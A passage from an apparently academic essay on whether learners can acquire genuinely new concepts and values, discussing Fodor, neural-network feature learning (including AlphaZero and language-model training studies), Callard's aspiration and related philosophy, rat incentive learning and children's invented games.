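Before training, the hidden unit gives 0.4 for any small block and 0.1 for any large one, whatever its colour. The error is largest on the small red block, so the first step raises w₂ the most, from 0 to 0.05, while w₁ rises to 0.32 and b stays the same. After about 200 steps, every output is within about 0.03 of the right answer. The weights are approaching w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1, which give the "after" columns in the table. The hidden unit now responds only to small red blocks.

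The network developed a unit that detects small red blocks, although the labels marked only which blocks were daxes, and small red blocks are not daxes. But SMALL AND RED combines two features the network could already detect, so the example shows only how a new combination can arise.

### Is a set of weights a hypothesis?

At the Cognitive Science Society symposium in 2005, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a general argument against learning anything new. If we call X, the set of all states a learning system could end up in, its hypothesis space, then the system never arrives at anything new, because X was there from the beginning. Smolensky thought this was a tautology. He said the interesting questions were what X is like for human beings and what process leads them to the right place in it.

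Fodor objected that this trivialised his argument. He said that a learner tests hypotheses only if its states have logical form, meaning parts arranged somewhat like the parts of a sentence. Whether an observation confirms a hypothesis depends on that structure. He added that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, have no notion of logical form.

If Fodor is right about this, he can't use the easy answer to neural networks. The numbers 0.3, 0 and 0.1 are not a sentence about daxes. So a network that moves away from them is not rejecting a hypothesis, and Fodor's premise that a learner must have the concepts in its hypotheses does not apply to it. He could still deny that the network gains a *concept*, and he did think connectionists were not explaining concepts. But a network whose final weights were always possible need not have had the final representation all along. The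 connections in a brain also have a limited set of possible strengths, and we can't infer from this which thoughts a person already has.

### Fixed features and changing features

Some kinds of training do look like choosing from a menu. Let f(x;θ) be a network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to where they started,

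f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ−θ₀).

Here ∇f(x;θ₀) lists how fast the output for x would change with each weight at the start of training. These rates work as fixed features of the input, and training changes only how much of each one is added. Some very wide networks stay close to this approximation throughout training.

In the dax network, the hidden unit starts out active for all four blocks, so the rates for w₁, w₂ and b are −2x₁, −2x₂ and −2. A learner with only these features can compute only weighted sums of them, so it can never compute XOR. Training would bring its output close to ½ for every block. The real network follows exactly the same path for seven steps. The seventh step takes b just below zero, which makes the hidden unit inactive for large blue blocks. From then on the features change, and the network can go on to learn XOR.

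This seems a natural place to draw the line between choosing a hypothesis and gaining a representation, because a learner with fixed features mixes what it already has, while changing features give it something no mixture would have. However, a learner with fixed features may also succeed. Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0 and b = −0.1. The hidden unit gives 0.5 for small blocks and 0 for large ones, so it again ignores colour, but the output's rate of change with w₂ is now −2 for small red blocks and 0 for all others. If we keep these features fixed, lower w₁ by 0.5 and raise w₂ by 1, the approximation gives XOR exactly.

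So the second network had a detector for small red blocks from the start, in its sensitivity to one weight, although no unit responded specifically to them. The first network had no such detector until training produced one. We can't determine which kind of history a network had from its success at the task, so we have to look at how its features changed. Even then, a change in features shows only that a unit has a new response. We need a further argument to show that the response represents anything.

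### From responses to representations

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented a larger network at the same symposium. It had an input unit for each of eight things, including a canary, a robin, a pine and a rose, and one for each of four contexts, like "can". When the network received "canary" and "can", it had to produce everything a canary can do, such as fly and sing. At first it represented all eight things in nearly the same way. Training first separated its representations of animals from those of plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees, and finally each thing from its closest neighbour.

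Rogers and McClelland then trained a network on four such families of eight, with no inputs or outputs shared between families. Its hidden units grouped things from different families that played the same role within their own family. Rogers concluded that the network had learned something that does not reduce to the properties it started with. He added that the result depended on innate starting points, such as which properties the network can detect and how its units are connected.

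In a later discussion, McClelland said it was an illusion that a learner must have a concept before learning anything about it. He argued that a network can start with a few hidden units with random weights and develop useful internal representations through training. He believed that what the hidden layers learn becomes what a person can think about. Fodor replied that there was "nothing in your theory which sustains that belief", because the theory was only about matching outputs to inputs.

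These networks give Fodor some support, because what they learn is still far from a concept in his sense, which can be used in any thought whatever. The hidden unit in the dax network serves one task, and the network cannot use it to represent the possibility that a block in the next room is small and red. Rogers's network can do a little more. If it represents a new bird close to the robin and the canary, it will predict that the bird has wings without being given that information.

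Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that training can turn something that represents nothing into a representation. Connectionists say that their representations are distributed over many units, and Fodor asked what those units are. If they are neurons, he said, the claim is only about how brains implement thoughts, and if they are smaller representations, it is the old and unsuccessful project of building concepts out of parts. Shea replies that a unit can carry information without representing anything, as smoke carries information about fire. In one network that classified colours, the input was twelve measurements of reflected light, each written as eight binary digits, for a total of 96 input units. It is hard to see what any one digit could represent by itself.

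Shea's main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that learned to turn written English into sounds. Before training, its hidden layer did not separate vowels from consonants. After training, the layer's patterns of activity fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. Shea argues that on Fodor's theory of content, the first group represents vowels. It also responds to certain letter shapes, but only because responding to vowels helped the network get the sounds right. On Shea's own theory, a state represents whichever of its correlates explains why training made the network successful. The first group again represents vowels, and the hidden unit in the dax network represents small red blocks.

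Fodor assumed that if a psychological process produces a new representation, the meanings of the old ones must explain the step, as they do in the step from UNMARRIED and MAN to BACHELOR. In NETtalk, the input letters affect how the hidden layer develops, but nothing defines VOWEL in terms of letters. Shea still counts this as learning, because it extracts information from the environment. He says the same about a baby who learns to recognise John. Newborns tend to look at moving patterns laid out roughly like a face, and this gives a second system enough examples to learn what distinguishes John's face from others. If the concept JOHN were only triggered, it would be an accident that babies get it from John.

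Shea's argument shows that Fodor missed a possibility. Whether NETtalk is an example of it is less certain, since that depends on which theory of content is right. NETtalk's designers also supplied the correct sounds, so someone could define a vowel by listing some of them, though the network did not do this. Shea also deliberately moves between concepts and representations that have no separable parts. The vowel group may be a representation, but NETtalk cannot combine it with others to form a thought.

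### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the trained network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became predictable at around the same stage of training, when the network's opening play was also changing quickly. This is good evidence that useful features can arise without anyone specifying them. But a search for human concepts can't show whether a network has also learned concepts that humans lack.

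Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not have. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network, with as many zeros as possible. To find v, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with a worse sequence it had considered. At each step t they required

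v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t),

where z⁺(t) is the layer's activity in the preferred sequence and z⁻(t) its activity in the worse one. So v picks out something that is more present when AlphaZero plays well. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

They then discarded most of the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves, and trained it on examples of the concept. It improved much more than when they trained it on randomly chosen positions. Requiring such low agreement removed 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the rest, based on whether v was easier to reconstruct from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games than from its activity during games between human grandmasters. This test measures what people play, as AlphaZero's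 network represents it, so a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely use could pass as new.

In one of the positions, the natural move is to put a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first puts it on another square, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the central one. The pushed pawn weakens Black's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero can come out ahead by giving up its queen, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

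Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to solve puzzles based on such concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

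Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and suggest that the players may simply have become more inclined to look for surprising moves. The study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions.

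The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero is better evidence that the network gained something during training, because it included that comparison. But neither experiment shows a gain in expressive power. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against normal human principles, and anyone who knows the rules could state each plan move by move. The grandmasters seem to have lacked these ideas in the sense that matters to a chess player, which is that they did not think of them at the board.

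### Features that form during language-model training

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and engineers can save copies of it as training proceeds. Researchers compare these copies using a crosscoder, which is a second, smaller learning system. A crosscoder breaks the activity inside several copies into one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a separate vector for each copy, which describes what it contributes there. For an early copy with vector d₁ and a late copy with vector d₂,

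share of the late copy = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. A share near ½ means that both copies use the feature, and a share near 1 means that only the late copy does.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features begin to form around the same point in training and that more complex ones appear later. They also linked the development of features to how well the model performs. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) similarly tests whether a feature matters by estimating how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the feature were switched off. Such tests are useful because a pattern in a model's activity may have no effect on what the model does.

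The timing varies from model to model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the final stage of computation, which turns a model's internal activity into a prediction about words. In three Pythia models, this stage changed most between training steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. In OLMo-2-7B, it changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through the main training phase. In Pythia, the planned increase in step size ends during this period, so the change may partly reflect the training schedule. Nearly all individual features in the largest Pythia model persisted once they had formed, while most in OLMo-2-7B emerged late and some in the smaller Pythia models peaked early and then faded.

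Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, compared models of different sizes and at different stages of training, and found clear thresholds in both for when a feature appears. Other work finds that models learn broad categories before narrow ones, as Rogers and McClelland's network did. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a two-layer language model learned to distinguish animals from plants before it learned finer distinctions. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on an artificial grammar and saved every 1,000 steps. The model had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000 of 150,000 and learned narrower ones later.

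*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* also gives a mathematical reason. In simplified models, the time at which a pattern appears is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. To see why, let s be how strongly a network has learned a pattern, and suppose that s is the product of two equal weights. If the pattern's full strength is σ, training by small steps on squared error gives

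ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

While s is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2σ, so a stronger pattern appears sooner. If s is exactly zero it stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with no prior probability never gains any. Someone who agrees with Fodor might conclude that the network must have had a little of every pattern to begin with. Random weights do, but only in the way that random letters contain bits of every novel.

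A feature that seems to appear halfway through training might have been there earlier. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns that crosscoder features are not the ground truth about what is in a network. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one common way of training crosscoders can make a feature that two models share look as if it belongs to only one. The studies are therefore good evidence that language models come to use features they were not using before, but weaker evidence about exactly when any particular feature begins.

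### Goals stated in learned features

An agent can use features like these to state its goals. Let φ(s) be the activity of its hidden units in state s, and let e be an example of what it wants. Its goal-achievement function might be

R(s) = 1 if the distance between φ(s) and φ(e) is less than ε, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose φ is the hidden unit h from the dax network, ε is 0.05 and the example is a small red block. Before training, every small block gives 0.4, so a small blue block in the box counts as success. After training, only a small red block counts. The formula and the example are the same, but the agent now has a goal that it could not have set in these terms before. If the agent's goal generator picks examples and applies this formula, its goal space has changed without anyone adding a goal to it.

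The agent may also lose goals in this way. Suppose it had stored the number 0.4 instead of the example. Before training, any small block would have satisfied that goal, but afterwards no block gives 0.4, so the agent can never succeed. Designers can avoid this if they stop updating the features, but then the features will produce no new goals.

Learned features could also help the robot that could not aim to put something round in the box. Training alone is not enough, because the robot's sensors do not distinguish a small red ball from a small red cube. But if the robot gets a camera, the two will produce different images. If its training then makes the difference matter, for instance because round things roll away when it pushes them, a hidden unit may come to respond to roundness. The robot could then set itself the goal of collecting round things without ever having framed a hypothesis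 about roundness. A defender of Fodor's 1975 argument could say that the camera and the network's design had made this possible from the start, but the robot still could not have generated the goal before its training.

However, a network learns to represent a difference only if doing so helps it in training. The dax network came to detect small red blocks only because that reduced its errors, and AlphaZero's features developed because they helped it to win. Schut and colleagues distinguish AlphaZero's final aim, which in every position is to get the best result it can, from the intermediate aims of a particular plan, such as capturing a certain piece. A grandmaster who has understood the bishop manoeuvre can now aim to provoke that pawn, but she does it to win the game, which she already wanted to do.

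## How can someone come to value what they do not yet value?

The grandmaster who learned AlphaZero's manoeuvre already wanted to win, but many goals take more than a new idea to adopt. A man may have every concept in the goal of spending his evenings listening to string quartets without wanting to spend them that way. To adopt the goal, he has to come to want it, and it is not obvious how he could if nothing he cares about now gives him a reason to.

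He might go to concerts to please his boss. It is harder to explain how he could come to care about the music for its own sake, which philosophers call valuing it. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017) adopts Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. On this account, someone who values a thing believes it is good, has feelings that depend on how it fares, sees it as a source of reasons to act, and thinks these responses are justified. Callard believes opera is valuable, but she doesn't value it. Her friends would understand if her mother, who loves opera, spent a fortune on a trip to Bayreuth, but they would be mystified if Callard did.

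### The regress

Suppose a woman sets out to acquire a new value. If her existing values give her a reason to do so, they already implied the new one, and she has only worked out what she cared about all along. If they give her no reason, she acquires the new value by accident or through someone else's influence rather than by choice.

The argument comes from Galen Strawson, who used a version of it in 1994 to conclude that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, a paper on the argument, sets out its central steps. To be ultimately responsible for the way she is, a person must have consciously chosen to be that way. But to make that choice, she must already have had preferences, values or ideals to choose by. We can then ask how she got them, and so on back to an infant who could not choose anything.

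In her chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Callard adapts the argument to values. Suppose someone values E, discovers that M is a means to E, and starts to value M. She has found a means and not a new end. If she used to hate M, we need to know why she embraced M instead of giving up E. Perhaps she cared about E more than she hated M, in which case her old values settled the matter, or perhaps nothing settled it and she acted on a whim.

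The argument resembles the one Fodor gave in 1975. Let V₀ be the values a person starts with, and let Cl(V) be everything that a set of values V gives her reason to value, including V itself, once she knows all the relevant facts. Working out the consequences a second time adds nothing, so

Cl(Cl(V)) = Cl(V).

If at every stage a person adopts only what her values at the previous stage gave her reason to adopt, then all her later values lie inside Cl(V₀). This holds even if she takes decades to reach them, just as it may take a long time to build a complex concept out of primitives.

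This argument challenges the claim that people can give *themselves* new values. Unlike Fodor's argument, it does not suggest that anything has to be innate, because everyone agrees that parents, friends and accidents give people new values.

Approving or disapproving of one's own values doesn't help someone acquire a new one. Callard imagines a person with exactly three values who asks whether the first is worth having. If she uses that value in reaching her answer, the test is unfair. If she asks what someone with only the other two should value, the answer doesn't apply to her. She might ask instead whether the first value fits with the other two. But even if she concludes that she ought to give it up, she can go on valuing the same thing.

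### How far deliberation can go

The regress looks weaker if working out what one's values imply is a looser process than the notation suggests. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, argues that a person has a reason to do something only if deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motives. These include her loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as her desires. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic, but he does not.

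Williams thinks deliberation involves more than looking for means. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make an evening entertaining. Someone who wants a change may stop wanting it after picturing the result in detail, and imagination can also create desires. Williams thinks that no fixed line separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. If he is right, Cl(V₀) has no definite boundary, and some changes of heart fall between the two options that the regress allows.

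Williams does think there are limits. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family may say he has a reason to join anyway, but Williams thinks this could be true only if Owen would come to want to join by deliberating rationally. Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could start. A stirring speech might change his mind, but it would not show him a reason he already had.

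The man who is indifferent to quartets may be luckier than Owen, since he might come to value them by imagining his way from something he already loves, such as dancing. But if he hears only a pleasant blur, he can't imagine what it is like to follow four voices at once, and following them may be most of what there is to value in a quartet.

### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes how a person's existing ends can give them reason to acquire a new one that is not merely a means. A teenager called Kate wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She settles on surgery, and in time she cares about it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original aim a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

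Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery in order to settle on a career without pursuing it as a means to having one, because her reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from her reasons for *pursuing* it. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate. But she satisfied her wish to settle on a career when she chose surgery, and her interest in surgery does not depend on her still having that wish.

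This seems to answer the first half of the regress. Kate's old values gave her reason to find some career to care about. They did not imply everything a devoted surgeon has reason to care about, and she may later give up things that mattered to her at sixteen for the sake of surgery. So Cl(V₁) can contain values that Cl(V₀) did not, even though she chose surgery for a reason.

The same idea explains why the girl in the bedroom would want to get a ball into a bin. Schmidtz thinks that people simply find themselves wanting to be good at what they do, and he quotes the philosopher Sarah Broadie's remark that people set up trivial ends for the satisfaction of achieving them correctly. The girl is bored and wants something to do. Once she has made up her game, she wants the ball to go in, and for half an hour she needs no further reason. Most newly combined goals, including Gareth Wild's plan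 to park in every space, probably draw on motivation the person already had.

Coming to value something new still requires a starting point. Schmidtz quotes Harry Frankfurt's view that nobody can ask how to live unless she already cares about something. Schmidtz accepts a version of this, but compares the starting point to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. A person might begin with a bare instinct to survive and look for things to live for because they strengthen her will to live. She might end up wanting to survive for the sake of those things. Schmidtz offers this only as a possible history.

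Callard asks how Kate gets from wanting some career to wanting to be a surgeon. If she picked surgery at random, the choice was not really hers, and if she picked it because it suited desires she already had, it was a means to satisfying them. The objection is a little too quick, because Kate could try several careers more or less at random and keep the one that held her interest, much as a learner keeps a lucky hypothesis that fits the evidence. But then her choice depends mainly on surgery holding her interest, which Schmidtz's distinction does not explain. Schmidtz himself says that people come to love someone by growing into a commitment step by step, not by an act of will.

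### Choices whose value nobody can know beforehand

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is how much the agent values each. In an interview with The Good Men Project, the philosopher L. A. Paul says that this works well for choosing an ice cream flavour. It works less well when the outcome is unlike anything the chooser has experienced. According to Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2015), people who decide whether to have a child often try to imagine what it would be like, but they can know very little about that. They may have no number to put in for U(o).

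*Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) opens with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire, which you must accept or refuse at midnight. His followers are charming and think you should obviously say yes, but they are judging as vampires. Suppose you now value staying human at 10 and becoming a vampire at 2, but after becoming a vampire you would value them at 1 and 9. The formula doesn't specify which pair to use. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whom Callard discusses, thought that any answer would arbitrarily favour either the person you are now or the person you would become.

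A critic of Paul could say that we can ask people who have been through it. Paul and a colleague are themselves surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, according to the John Templeton Foundation. If nine parents in ten were glad they had a child, that would be good evidence about how a new parent is likely to feel. Paul replies in her book that someone who decides on such evidence alone is no longer choosing from her own point of view. That is a drawback, but patients often accept it when they choose a treatment, and it doesn't make the choice irrational. A better reply for Paul is that surveys can supply only the second pair of numbers, and the question was whether to use that pair.

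Paul suggests that a person could choose in order to discover what her new preferences would be. Callard objects that this reason is too general, since it supports having a child and moving abroad equally. It would also support accepting Dracula's offer. Paul could answer that someone may be curious about one new life and not another, but we would then need to know where that curiosity came from.

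Callard also denies that such changes usually happen in one leap. Thomason's review of Callard's book, also titled *Aspiration*, explains Callard's view that people who become parents have often watched other people's children and imagined having their own long before they decide to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* similarly describes love as changing people gradually, from a smile to coffee to dinner. This is convincing for love and for many parents, but it does not help with the Dracula case or with someone deciding whether to have an operation that would give her a new sense. Small steps also don't answer the regress by themselves, because we can ask about each step whether the person's earlier values gave her a reason to take it.

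### Reasons that point ahead

Callard calls the person who works to acquire a new value an aspirant. Her example is Bill, who has never cared for classical music. He signs up for a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and subscribes to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relax him or make him look sophisticated, and it takes time and money away from the things he already values. If he says he is doing it for music's intrinsic value, his words sound hollow, because he can't yet appreciate that value.

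Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, calls Bill's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a reason he does not fully have yet. One side of such a reason appeals to the person he is now, and only the person he hopes to become will see the other side clearly. A student fighting to stay awake in a music class might promise herself chocolate for making it to the end of the symphony, whether she wants to appreciate the music or only wants an easy grade. But a student who wants to appreciate it would give up the chocolate if it stopped helping her hear more in the music.

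Callard thinks the regress arises because we assume that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. She proposes instead that the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to live up to it. The change is then not random, because the two selves are connected, but the new value still does not follow from the old ones. Callard answers the worry that a person who does not exist yet cannot cause anything by saying that the causes are ordinary. Bill's present desires and ideas move him to buy the ticket. The later self matters only when we ask whether those desires and ideas are getting things right.

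An opponent will say that Bill must already have liked music a little, and that this liking explains his efforts just as a long-held value would. Callard compares such a weak liking to the mud of a swamp, which is something to stand on but not firm ground. By contrast, when she decided to eat meat again while visiting relatives in Hungary, she already cared fully about being a good guest, so she could see beforehand exactly what she would gain.

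Since an opponent can redescribe any single example, she relies mostly on college students. Many of her students had never heard of philosophy before they arrived, and some left caring deeply about it. She denies that curiosity drove them all along, because people can be curious only about what they think there is to learn. This is good evidence that people acquire values they did not set out to acquire, though many of these students may have been drawn into philosophy more than they strove to value it.

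Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, agrees that Callard has noticed something real but finds her theory baffling. Wolfson objects that Callard's learners seem to respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them, and that a proleptic reason turns out to be an ordinary reason the learner already has, combined with a better one she lacks. Wolfson is probably right about many students, who enjoy a tune or a joke in Plato and want more. That would make the start of the process easier to explain, but it would leave open how liking a tune becomes caring about music.

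Another difficulty is whether the later self's approval shows that the change was a success. A boy who works his way up in a gang may become a man who is proud of his life, so he has succeeded by his later self's standard. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of Callard's book, denies that he aspired, on the grounds that being a gangster has no value and nobody can learn a value that does not exist. But then Bill's change counts as learning because music is worth valuing, not because his later self approves of it. Callard's answer to the regress therefore depends on there being facts about what is worth valuing, which many philosophers deny.

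Callard concludes that Williams was wrong to think that all reasons start from existing motives, because learning to value something is not a way of satisfying values one already has. Williams might have replied that the boundary he drew around such reasons was always vague enough to include Bill's. They disagree more about what to call Bill's progress than about what happens to him, and neither says much about how hearing the music changes what Bill cares about.

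### Learning by tasting

In his 1997 book *Practical Induction*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram gives experience a larger role, arguing that people learn what matters much as they learn what the world is like. They find one thing absorbing and another tedious, treat these reactions as evidence, and generalise from them. Without this ability, people in new circumstances would be stuck with aims they formed in old ones. Against Williams, Millgram gives the example of a man whose insensitivity prevents him from seeing what he is missing. Experience might reveal it to him even though deliberation will not.

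A natural reply is that people learn from experience only which things satisfy the desires they already have. On this view, a man who enjoys his first oyster has found another way to get a pleasant taste. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine showed that even this discovery requires learning we might not expect.

In one set of experiments, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then made some of them hungry and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything, so that they could not learn about the food during the test. The hungry rats pressed more only if they had previously eaten the pellets while hungry. Likewise, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when full. In a related experiment, rats became ill after drinking a sugar solution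 they had worked for. In a later test they pressed for it as much as healthy rats did, unless they had tasted it again since the illness.

Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. The hungry rats had learned that pressing brought pellets, and they needed food, but they did not work harder until they had found out what the pellets were like to eat when hungry. So representing an outcome and needing it were not enough to make them pursue it more. But the experiments measure only how hard a rat works, and nothing suggests that a rat thinks its appetite is justified, so what the rats acquired is at most part of valuing in Scheffler's sense.

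A defender of the regress could say that the rats were born liking food when hungry, so experience added nothing to V₀. This holds only if V₀ contains everything a creature would come to like on contact. On that reading, Bill already valued Schubert in his cradle, and saying that experience added nothing is as empty as saying that a baby possesses QUARK. If V₀ contains only what the creature cares about now, experience can give it values outside Cl(V₀). The rats' change isn't an accident either, because it depends on what the pellets are like for a hungry rat. A value can therefore come from a response to the thing itself without following from earlier values, which is a third option that the regress leaves out.

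Unlike the rats, Bill chooses to be changed, in the sense that he buys the subscription and keeps turning up. He controls which experiences he has but not how he responds to them. People usually seem to have about that much control over what they come to love.

### Aspirants and placeholders

Bill resembles the children Carey describes, who recite number words as placeholders before the words mean anything to them. He acts as though he loves music, and the words "the value of music" mean almost nothing to him when he first says them. Like the children, he borrows a practice from people who understand it and comes to understand it by taking part.

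Learning a concept differs from learning a value in several ways. A child can count seven shells correctly, and anyone can check her answer, before she understands what the number words mean. But Bill could attend every concert, learn to name every movement and still be bored, in which case he would not have acquired the value. The child also keeps her number words once she understands them, while the music student eventually stops needing the chocolate. The child need not notice that her words lack a meaning, whereas an aspirant has to know that her appreciation falls short. Finally, a child can acquire the concept GHOST although there are no ghosts, but on Callard's view nobody can learn to value what has no value.

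Bill also needs a way to tell whether he has achieved his goal. At first, he might rely on his teacher to tell him whether he is listening well, as the robot relied on a woman to tell it what a dax was. But Callard points out that an aspirant can't leave the appreciation of music to her teacher, the way a patient can leave medical knowledge to her doctor and still get what she wants. The aspirant has to start judging for herself, and her standards change as she does. After a year, Bill may decide that what he counted as listening well in the first month was only recognising the tunes.

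## Do people and machines that set their own goals invent new ones?

Bill had a teacher, an orchestra and a few centuries of music to help him towards his new goal. Most people who set a goal have similar help, so before we credit a person or a machine with inventing one, we need to know what they started with. This includes the vocabulary in which they state their goals, the world they act in, the test of whether they have succeeded, and whatever makes them choose one goal over another. We can then ask whether the goal was only newly adopted, was a new combination of old concepts, or needed a new primitive concept.

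### Children who make things harder for themselves

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether preschool children go to needless effort when they play. In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds each fetched something twice, once as a favour and once as a game. In one room, a box of stickers lay in the middle of a carpet, and a spiral of coloured dots led to it. In another, pencils stood in a cup on a low desk, and more pencils hung on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. For the favour, the experimenter said that she needed the stickers or a pencil and asked for help. For the game, she suggested that the child play a game of getting them while she did paperwork.

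When the children were playing, 25 of the 38 made the task harder, compared with 7 of the 38 when they were helping. The difference was clearest with the stickers, where 12 of the 19 children who were playing took a detour, hopped or did something similar, and none of the 19 who were helping did. With the pencils, 13 of 19 players and 7 of 19 helpers went for the wall, a difference that could be due to chance.

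The players did not behave at random. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers kept to the spiral. Chu and Schulz call this conditionally rational, because the children acted efficiently once they had accepted a pointless restriction. A child who is helping solves the problem

minimise the length of the path, given that it ends at the box,

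and a child who is playing solves the problem

minimise the length of the path, given that it ends at the box AND keeps to the spiral.

The player's goal is the helper's goal with a condition added, so it is a new combination of concepts the child already had.

It is less clear how much of this the children invented. The experimenters laid out the spiral to make play easy to record, and a dotted path is an obvious thing to follow. But a few children did more than follow the dots, without anyone suggesting it. Six went round the spiral twice before taking the stickers, one went round five times, and one walked it backwards. Another used her first pencil to swat at a second one. These children are better evidence of invention than the larger number who simply followed the dots.

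In two further experiments, children searched for something instead of fetching it. In the first, a ball could be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve on the other. In the second, a music button could be on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. When four- and five-year-olds needed the ball for a ramp or the music to make a puppet dance, only 9 of 40 in the first experiment and 10 of 40 in the second began with the larger set. When the experimenter offered them a game of hide-and-seek and asked where they wanted to play, 24 and 30 chose the larger set. Most of these children knew they had chosen the harder search, since 15 of the 24 and 21 of the 30 said the smaller set would be easier. The 29 three-year-olds in the second experiment mostly chose the larger set whether they needed the music or were playing hide-and-seek.

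The game always came second in these two experiments, and the experimenter asked a different question each time, so play may not explain the whole difference. Hide-and-seek with one drawer is also hardly a game, so a child who wants to play may need the other eleven drawers, and the extra effort would then be part of what she wants.

Children also treat wasted effort as a sign of play in others. Chu and Schulz showed 24 children, aged three to six, three stories in which two characters did the same job, one less efficiently than the other, and asked which character was playing. In one story, for example, one character collected sticks from the ground while the other jumped for sticks in a tree. Fourteen children picked the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine did so in two.

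Chu and Schulz suggest that people enjoy setting their own goals because play rewards thinking more than it rewards learning. That is plausible, but the experiments show only that children adopt such goals. They did not test whether the goals give children any ideas.

### Games made up in a simulated bedroom

The people who invented games for Davidson and colleagues had more freedom than the children. The 114 participants explored a simulated bedroom full of toys and described a game in their own words, including how to set it up and score it. They could then play the game and revise it. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and have a scoring system, but participants were not asked to be original.

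The players relied on what they already knew about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls or throw the laptop or the chair. One player who wanted to throw a beach ball specified that it should land *on* the bin, because it was too big to go in. They also drew on familiar games, since throwing a ball into a bin from a marked spot is similar to basketball.

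Davidson and colleagues then built a program to generate games of its own. It scores each game g with

f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) is a list of 89 features, such as the length of the game's program, whether its parts refer to one another, and whether anyone in the recorded play sessions had managed to do what it requires. The weights θ come from a comparison between the 98 human games and 100,352 damaged copies, in which the researchers had replaced a random piece with another random piece. A high score therefore means roughly that a game looks like something a person would make up.

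The program keeps a grid of 2,000 cells, each for a different kind of game. It takes a game from the grid, changes it at random, and keeps the result if the matching cell is empty or holds a game with a lower score. The grid starts with randomly generated games and contains none of the human ones. The 98 human games would fill only 47 of the cells, so the other 1,953 are for kinds of game that no participant had made.

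A hundred new people then rated games on five-point scales without knowing where the games came from. Some games were made by people, some by the program in the same cells as the human games, and some by the program in cells with no human example. The table shows how much higher the human games scored. The differences are in the units of the statistical model, not in rating points. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

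| Rating | Human games compared with program's games in the same cells | Human games compared with program's games in new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* |
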